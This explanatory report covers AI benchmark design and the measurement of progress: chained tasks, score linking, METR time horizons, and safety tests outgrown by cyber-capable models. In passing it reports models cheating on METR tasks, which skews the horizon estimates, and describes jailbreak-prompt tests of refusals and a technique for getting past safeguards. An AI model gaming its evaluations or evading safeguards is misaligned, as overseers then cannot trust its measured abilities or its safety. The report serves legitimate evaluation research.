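Chaining steps together also helps a tester distinguish between systems less than the scores suggest. Two systems that succeed on 90% and 98% of single steps are eight points apart on those steps and 51 points apart on 13-step chains. However, 1,300 steps make only 100 chains, and a score based on 100 results is much less precise. The difference between the systems is 8.7 standard errors when the tester marks every step and 8.5 when she marks only the chains, so she learns about as much either way.

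Errors in the benchmark also compound as chains get longer. If 1% of steps contained an error that makes correct work fail, a perfect system would complete 88% of the 13-step chains, half of the 69-step chains and 6% of the 277-step chains. Designers who lengthen the chains to keep ahead of better models would therefore need to make each step more reliable.

The better reason to chain problems is that long work may require skills that short work doesn't, such as keeping track of earlier results or noticing a mistake before it spreads. In that case the steps aren't independent, and a system's score on the chain will differ from the score predicted from single steps. A tester can check for this difference by reporting both scores.

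### Four conveniences to give up

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the usual design for a reasoning test no longer works because models now do so well on such tests. These tests use only text, their tasks take an expert a few hours at most, the answers are easy to mark, and experts do better than AI. Epoch AI said designers should give up at least one of these features, though it accepts that the resulting tests take more time and money to build.

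Dropping the requirement that a benchmark be text only seems to take the least effort. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. They gave models the assembly manual and asked at which step a person would first use each part. The best models were right about 40% of the time. People seemed to finish the task in well under half an hour, though the team tested this only lightly. One person can make a test like this in a week, which probably also suggests that models may master it soon.

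For benchmarks that give up *short tasks*, Epoch AI suggests large software projects and long runs of games. A single round of a strategic card game such as *Magic: The Gathering* may be short, but people become good at it over many games, and a test could measure whether an AI system improves in the same way. MirrorCode also uses long tasks, and its history suggests that length alone may not keep a benchmark difficult for long. Longer tasks also cost more per attempt. In MirrorCode's experiments, a single run could use hundreds of millions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and sometimes a billion.

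If testers give up easy marking, they can use work that has no single right answer. One way to mark such work is to use judges who already assess it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules they used for human contestants. Two judges mark each solution against a detailed scheme and argue about difficult cases. Epoch AI proposes doing the same with law reviews, short-story competitions and prizes for research papers.

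Human marking used to be far too expensive for tests with thousands of answers. It makes more sense now that a single attempt at a large task can cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, because the marker's fee is a small part of the total. A language model can also mark the answers. APEX-Agents, a test of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, gives the marking model a list of specific points to check, such as whether an answer names the contract clause that a data leak violated. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, finds this method credible but is less convinced by models that mark on a general impression of quality.

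The last feature is *expert superiority*. A test can measure performance beyond what people can do, provided someone can recognise a better answer. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to give a certain 500-digit number may be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved mathematics problems of this kind, and each contributor writes the program that checks solutions.

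Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak, and a wrong key can't cap the score. But there are few of them, because it is hard to think of a problem that is unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. Epoch AI's podcast calls this the main bottleneck and says AI is not yet much help with it. With only 20 problems, the difference between a model that solves one and a model that solves four is only about 1.5 standard errors. A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because no one knows whether a problem is slightly too hard for the model or has no solution at all. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may be trained on it.

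Optimisation problems avoid some of these difficulties, because every improvement raises the score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up programs for numerical work. Such a test gives a score from the start, and it can still measure progress after a system passes the best human result.

### Harder isn't the same as more relevant

All these designs can keep scores low for longer, but a very hard test can still be useless to a hospital or a software company. El Filali and Bedar relay a second, less noticed piece of advice from Press, which is to ask whether a system that solved the benchmark would make anyone more productive. Many tests resemble IQ puzzles, or pose medical questions as multiple choice, which is not how patients present their problems. SWE-bench does much better by this standard, because programmers fix bugs every day. Its faulty hidden tests show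 that realistic tasks still need sound marking.

A benchmark can leave plenty of room for higher scores and still be a poor measure of the ability people use it to track. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours, one powerful chip and web access to improve a small language model through further training. Epoch AI recommends it as a test without a human ceiling, and the best score in May was 51.1%. It may be a poor measure of progress towards AI that improves itself, though many people read it as one. As shash42 points out, ten hours on one chip is too little for most advanced methods. The best strategy is usually to download text written by a stronger model and train the small one to imitate it, which the leading agents do in most of their runs. An agent improving the most advanced model in the world would have no stronger model to copy.

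Adamczewski worries that the problem is general. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. He suspects that something about long, messy work is hard to fit into any benchmark, so designers will keep overestimating what a high score means. His other example is OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on tasks from a wide range of office jobs. He says OpenAI presented it as a leading indicator of automation, yet productivity statistics have not changed to match the high scores.

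A comparison with the Remote Labor Index supports him to some extent. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built that test from real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website. Human judges see the customer's brief and the work the customer accepted, then decide whether the AI's version would also have satisfied the customer. When Burnham and Adamczewski discussed the two tests on Epoch AI's podcast, models scored near the top of GDPval but far lower on the Remote Labor Index. Asked to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program, one system produced an unrecognisable blob. Both tests cover paid digital work, so a company that looked only at GDPval could badly misjudge what it could hand over to AI. However, most of the Upwork jobs involve pictures, sound or video, and models may have failed for that reason rather than because customers' jobs are more realistic.

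Burnham replies that people expect too much of benchmarks. A model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, but the test doesn't show whether it could run a laboratory. GDPval tasks come with the necessary documents and require a finished file, so a high score means that workers can delegate tasks like those. Burnham says this matches his own experience of delegating written reports. A high score doesn't mean that an AI system can do a whole job, which also involves meetings and half-explained requests. He advises designers to choose tasks that people care about in themselves, such as solving open problems in mathematics, so that the result doesn't have to be interpreted as a sign of some other ability.

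This reply works for people who read benchmarks as narrowly as Burnham does, but names such as GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam encourage a much broader reading. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously, but a reader who sees only the title and a percentage won't learn that. Designers could reduce the problem by naming tests after their tasks, as shash42 recommends, and by publishing a second score for the work the test is supposed to predict.

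Burnham also questions how much designers should care about making tests last. A team that spends six months building a large benchmark may find that models have mastered it before release. He would rather designers try a few difficult sample tasks on models early and drop the project if the models solve them. He thinks even a test that is saturated at release can be useful, because people learn from it that models can now do something that was in doubt. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools already let him build tests about twice as fast. If that continues, replacing a cheap test every few months may be a better use of money than trying to write one that lasts for years, at least for testers who don't need to compare scores from year to year.

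## How can scores be compared once the test has changed?

To tell whether AI is improving faster than it was three years ago, a forecaster needs to compare scores from year to year, and a new test makes that hard. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. The second test is clearly harder, but the two scores don't show how much harder. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks, which makes it difficult to track progress over long periods. Publishers of tests for people have dealt with the same problem for most of a century.

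### Changing the units

Psychologists give an IQ test to a large group of people, the *norming sample*, and set the group's average score to 100. A person's score then shows where they stand relative to that group. But later generations did better on the same questions. The political scientist James Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. This rise, known as the *Flynn effect*, has since slowed or reversed in some countries. Publishers respond by *renorming* their tests, which means giving them to a new sample and setting its average to 100.

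Someone who scores 100 on 20-year-old norms would therefore score about 94 on new ones with the same answers. The difference matters most near a cut score. Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability partly from an IQ of about 70 or below, and a man who scores 73 on 20-year-old norms might score 67 on current ones. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and lawyers in death penalty cases now argue about the age of the norms.

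Renorming also hides progress, because it resets each generation's average score to 100. Flynn could measure the rise only because researchers had given the same people both an older test and a newer one.

The SAT, an American college admissions test, had the opposite problem. The College Board had based the test's scale on the students who took it in 1941, whose average was 500. Far more students took the test in later decades, and by the early 1990s the average verbal score was below 430. In 1995 the College Board *recentred* the scale to bring the average back to about 500. An old verbal score of 500 became 580 for the same answers. Every old verbal score from 730 up became 800, so the new scale hid differences among the strongest students.

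A year before recentring the scores, the College Board had also changed the questions, dropping antonyms and allowing calculators. A printed table is enough to convert an old score into recentred units, apart from the detail lost at the top of the scale, but converting scores between different sets of questions first requires evidence of how hard each set is.

### Linking two sets of questions

Exam boards often repeat some old questions in a new version of a test. If this year's candidates match last year's on the repeated questions but score lower on the rest, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced. *Equating* uses such evidence to place scores from different versions on a common scale. Repeating questions is risky with AI systems, because a model may have trained on them in the meantime.

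The other method is to give both tests to the same test-takers. People get tired and learn from the first test, but a language model can start each run afresh. Suppose a language model scores 50% on test A and 20% on test B. In the Rasch model, where the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, a score of 50% means the language model's ability equals A's difficulty. A score of 20% means its ability is 1.39 logits below B's difficulty, since ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39. So B is 1.39 logits harder than A.

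A second model takes only B and scores 60%, which puts it 0.41 logits above B's difficulty and about 1.8 above A's, so it should score about 86% on A. The calculation is easier in odds. The first model's odds of success are 1 to 1 on A and 1 to 4 on B, so they are four times as high on A. The second model's odds should also be four times as high on A. They are 3 to 2 on B, which makes them 6 to 1 on A, or about 86%.

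This prediction assumes that A and B measure the same ability. If A tests arithmetic and B tests law, a model with unusually good legal training could score 60% on B and still do badly on A. The calculation also assumes that the items within each test are about equally hard. Finally, both models must have taken the tests under the same conditions, because a different harness alone can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

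The calculation also goes wrong if leaked answers inflated the first model's scores. If that model would have scored only 40% on A without them, the real difference in difficulty is 0.98 logits, and the second model should score 80% on A instead of 86%. Wrong answer keys make high predictions unreliable too. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a predicted score of 97% is higher than any model could get by answering correctly.

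Even with sound tests, the link is only as precise as the scores used to estimate it. If A and B have 100 items each, the estimated difference in difficulty has a standard error of 0.32 logits. The second model's predicted score on A could then reasonably lie between 76% and 92%, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the model's 60% score on B.

The method becomes unreliable when the linking model's score is near the maximum. If the model gets 99 of 100 items right on A and 95 of 100 on B, B looks 1.65 logits harder. One more mistake on A would shrink the difference to 0.95, while one fewer would make it infinite, because no finite ability predicts a perfect score. Testers who plan to replace a benchmark should therefore run several models on both the old and new versions while the old one still distinguishes them.

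### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, called "stitching". It assigns each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise as models become more capable. A computer then adjusts all these numbers together until the scores they predict are as close as possible to the published ones.

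The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The rise of about 41 points is roughly twice the distance between the two reference models, but it doesn't mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. If Epoch AI had assigned 0 and 1 instead, GPT-4 would score -0.21 and Astra 1.85, and the index would contain the same information.

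GPT-4 and Astra have few useful tests in common. School word problems are too easy to show what Astra can do, and research mathematics was far too hard for GPT-4. The index compares them through models in between, some of which share tests with GPT-4 and some with Astra. If no model had taken both old and new tests, the index could move all the newer models up or down 20 points relative to the older ones and fit the published scores just as well.

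The tests in this chain also have to be unsaturated, because a benchmark on which every recent model scores 99% can't place any of them precisely. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If four links each had an independent standard error of 0.32 logits, the distance between the two ends would have a standard error of 0.64 logits. Epoch AI reduces this error by using many models and benchmarks for each stretch of the scale, but it still needs a steady supply of harder tests to place the newest models.

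A single number also can't show uneven progress. For instance, Astra had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but almost no lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An index that gives each model one number has to average over such differences, and the average depends on which benchmarks it includes.

### The y-axis problem

When scores form a continuous line on a chart, people want to know how fast it rises. In November 2026 METR, the non-profit that helped develop MirrorCode, published the results of an investigation it had carried out inside Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmark results.

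"Twice as fast" here means about twice as many index points per year. That is twice as much progress only if a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as it does lower down. Some critics call this the *y-axis problem*, after the vertical axis of a chart.

Suppose a test has 100 questions at five levels of difficulty, with 60 questions at the third level and ten at each of the others. A model that masters one more level every year will score 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100. A chart of these scores would show a jump in the third year and then a slowdown, but only because the designer put most of the questions at the third level. On this view, benchmark scores can put models in a rough order and show when they pass a milestone, but they can't show that progress has doubled or that a model is halfway to some goal.

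Stitching deals with part of this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is, so a cluster of benchmarks at one difficulty doesn't produce a jump in the index as it would in a raw percentage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that estimated capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the method didn't use dates. This regularity is some evidence that the scale isn't badly distorted. But distances on the scale depend on the assumed curve linking capability to scores, and a curve with a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

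Stitching can't correct for abilities that nobody tests. Many benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and developers work hard on the same subjects. Twenty benchmarks that reward the same kind of training may provide little more evidence than three. According to Infobae, METR similarly warned that the index behind its Anthropic result covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also said the earlier pace used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled in speed, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

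### Measuring difficulty in hours

One way to address the y-axis problem is to use units that mean something outside the test. METR's *time horizon* measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and gives the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest had 66 single steps from software work, each taking a person one to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, had research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

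METR hired programmers to do many of the tasks and timed them. In one, they had to speed up a program that simulates financial trades, which took them about eight hours. The human time for a task is the average over successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. METR then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s × (log h - log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch curve with an adjustable slope, but a task's difficulty comes from human time instead of AI systems' scores. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty. If h is four hours and s is 0.6, the model completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

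A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Hours look like a natural unit because people know what an hour of work is and ratios between hours make sense. Lee calculates that GPT-5, which managed tasks of about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times as long as GPT-2, which managed about two seconds. METR can also place a new task on the scale by timing people on it, without a chain of models that took both versions of the test, so in principle the record can continue when the tasks change.

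In practice, changing the tasks still changed the scores. In January, METR (2026) released a revised suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat, and moved the tests to different software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 (56%), although the model was the same. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the revised suite with GPT-5's original score would have counted that 56% as progress. If horizons double every four months, that is about two and a half months of apparent improvement.

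METR avoided this mistake by retesting 14 models on the revised suite. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the two versions separately.

### Where the hours ran out

Time horizons can separate models whose percentage scores would bunch together near a ceiling. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. If the model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, there are almost no failures to constrain the fitted curve at that end.

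This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release.

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a measurement based on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The results then depended as much on how METR scored cheating as on the model's ability. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had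 cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, so no one could use these estimates to tell whether progress had sped up.

METR published a newer and longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These accounts are second-hand, so the exact figures deserve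 some caution.

The longer tasks restore some of the test's ability to measure stronger models, but the open-ended ones are hard to place on a scale of hours. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The difference between those two grades has no natural unit. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

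### Whose hours?

Estimates of how long a task takes humans are uncertain because the time depends on who does it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much this uncertainty matters. METR's original analysis treated each human time as exact, ignored failed attempts and sometimes relied on only a few people. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical programmers, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

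The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that changes with task length would be more serious. If METR found stronger programmers for its hardest tasks, for example, they would finish faster than typical programmers, so those tasks would look shorter than they should and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

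Human time also may not measure what is difficult for an AI system. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care behind METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. One task, a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. A person may spend much of that time reading a 3,000-word specification and keeping track of special cases, which may not be what makes the task hard for a model.

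Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to test how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. He estimated difficulty using item response theory, without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. So it was much easier for models to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

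Measuring in hours therefore reduces the y-axis problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model that crosses the flat stretch will seem to leap ahead on METR's chart after a modest improvement. The claim that it can now do 30-minute tasks may still be correct, and that may be all a manager needs to know when deciding what to delegate. But a forecaster who reads the leap as a sudden acceleration in ability would make the same mistake as with the unevenly packed test. Fithian suggests that testers publish how human time relates to difficulty for AI alongside the horizons, especially when they add longer tasks.

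Even a correct horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR had already listed several ways the tasks differ from ordinary work, including that a program can mark every task and that no task involves working with anyone else.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that time horizons depend heavily on the tasks used to measure them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, whereas the reported horizon on METR's new suite is a working week. Success rates also differed by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run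 finished models.

Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five ECI points, so forecasters have used ECI scores to estimate horizons for newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success, and finds that the horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long.

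Part of this gap comes from METR's unit, which is the time a task takes skilled programmers who are new to it. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the gap could shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. The rest could come from messier tasks, or from applying a rule of thumb beyond the models it was based on. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but it is weaker evidence that METR's trend is wrong for the kind of task METR measures.

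METR has since tried money as another natural unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about $2,500 worth of work, and the horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

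Any further gain in speed counts, so the test has no fixed set of answers to run out of. But contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and each further 1% is likely to be harder to gain. A model tested next year from a better starting point would face a different task, even though its score would still be in dollars.

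## What happens when a safety test is outgrown?

When a model outgrows a safety test, its developer loses the simplest argument for releasing it, which is that the model failed a task easier than the harm people are worried about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calls this an "inability" argument, and in November 2024 it published a template for making one about cyberattacks. During 2026 the argument stopped working in cybersecurity for the strongest models and became doubtful in other fields.

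### What a failure can rule out

Suppose a jeweller wants to know whether a certain thief could open her safe. She gives him an easier lock of the same make. If he works on it for a week with good tools and fails, she can stop worrying about him. If he opens it, she has learned little, because he may still be unable to open the safe.

Her reasoning works only if anyone who could open the safe could also open the cheap lock. If she had picked a lock that was harder to open than the safe, his failure wouldn't reassure her. It also wouldn't reassure her much if thieves usually get in by bribing the guard, since they wouldn't need to pick a lock at all.

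The thief also has to be trying, with the tools and time a real thief would have. This condition is hard to meet with AI models. AISI found that letting a model use more computing power in a test changes what it can do, so a model that fails under a low limit might still succeed under a higher one.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Her test would be passed by 98% of models with the capability and 20% of harmless ones. She should lower her estimate to about 0.3% if the new model fails and raise it to about 35% if it passes. A few years later, models are better at everything, and 95% of harmless ones pass. A pass now gives her almost no information, because her estimate stays at about 10%. She also has reason to start with an estimate above 10%, since models have become more capable.

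Testers face a trade-off in choosing how hard to make a task. The easier it is, the more confident they can be that a dangerous model would pass it, but harmless models will soon pass it too. A harder task stays useful for longer, but a dangerous model might fail it.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had set scores on shorter tasks below which it could easily rule this out. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores in the model's system card, the document that describes the model and its tests. With an experimental harness, the model more than doubled its usual performance on one automated test. *When the Evaluator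 Becomes the Evaluated* gives this result as a 427-fold speed-up, well past the 300-fold mark Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic still decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It relied mainly on general impressions of the model's long-term work and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future harnesses, though some thought it could with a powerful enough harness. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, confirms that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on this survey, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

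The conclusion was probably right. A model can do many short research tasks and still be unable to sustain a project for months, and people who use it every day are well placed to notice. But the judgments of 16 colleagues using the same model at the same company aren't independent, and their employer wanted to release the model. Outsiders also can't check the impressions of Anthropic's staff the way they can rerun a benchmark.

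The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that when a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has that property or admit that it needed better tests. thezvi still thinks Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose. Anthropic more or less admitted that it needed better tests, saying that it might build longer tasks but that future evaluations might have to rely more on expert judgement.

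As a precaution, Anthropic had also already promised to report on the risk that any leading model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 might sabotage its users' work. Each report would meet the standard that the company's policy requires above the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to do some of the extra safety work whether or not its staff had judged the model correctly.

Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, when it had 30 attempts at each, and 66% of those in CyberGym on the first attempt. Anthropic called all its cyber tests saturated, although 66% is well short of the maximum, and said current benchmarks could no longer track progress. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so the results didn't automatically trigger anything. Anthropic promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

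### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI began taking precautions before it had a clear result. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their scores on a hacking exercise from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework.

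A model reaches the highest level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI had not established that Astra met the definition, but it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

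Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the definition. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, but its training data could have included information about those flaws. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

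That last result is much stronger evidence than the perfect score. Models with quite different abilities could all score 100% on ExploitBench, whereas the experts watched Astra do something very close to what the definition describes. To show that a model is dangerous, a tester needs a task that only a dangerous model could complete, which is a different requirement from the one for ruling danger out.

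Once OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious harm, it had to argue that its safeguards would prevent that harm. It delayed parts of the model's development and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only barrier and attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and watches risky accounts more closely.

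Tests of safeguards can also become outdated, because attackers keep learning. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the defences of the best-protected systems. Safeguards also inconvenience honest users, and OpenAI expected its own to interrupt some legitimate security work. Still, a developer that takes precautions too early mostly loses time and customers, while waiting too long may help someone carry out a serious attack.

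### A network with 32 steps

AISI has had to replace its cyber tests repeatedly. It began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and later built simulated company networks called *cyber ranges*. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

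In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in three of ten, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

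AISI thought the April result showed that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI couldn't say what would happen on a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the range and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI had expected models to outgrow ranges like this, and planned new ones with active defences.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks were also becoming too easy for the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing this year's models with last year's, but it makes the test a poor way to rule out danger, since a real attacker can use more tokens. On the ranges, AISI allowed up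 to 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that limit.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Success rate therefore can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts a typical run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

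Even this result doesn't settle how dangerous the models are. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't show that it is harmless either, because a real attacker could choose a less secure target.

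FrontierCyber, an even harder test from the AI security company Irregular, has the same limitation. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, but none of the "Elite" ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups, so the labels don't reliably predict what models find difficult. The test leaves plenty of room to rank future models. But OpenAI had already concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and if OpenAI was right, a model can fail every Elite challenge and still be dangerous.

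### Can harder tests arrive in time?

Some evaluators expect tests to fall further and further behind models' capabilities. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks for measuring time horizons and timed two people on each, the timing would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design of the tasks. The best models can reportedly now finish tasks that take people about a working week, so 32-hour tasks would already be too short to rule much out. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the human time needed for a new set grows eightfold in a year.

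Benchmark designers at Epoch AI are less worried. On the organization's podcast, Tom Adamczewski agreed that tests of more impressive abilities cost more, but he expects people to pay more as the answers become more important. If models had saturated every other benchmark, he said, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham suggested judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He added that models had suddenly outgrown many tests around the time of GPT-4 and again when reasoning models appeared, and that designers found harder tests both times.

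Spending more money can also save some time, because people can work in parallel. A hundred specialists could finish the 3,200 hours in a week. Adamczewski thought three full-time engineers would have produced MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding programs, much faster. A safety test can also avoid some of the expense. METR needs human completion times to put tasks on a scale of hours, but a tester who wants to rule out a danger only needs to know that a dangerous model could do the task and that the model being tested can't.

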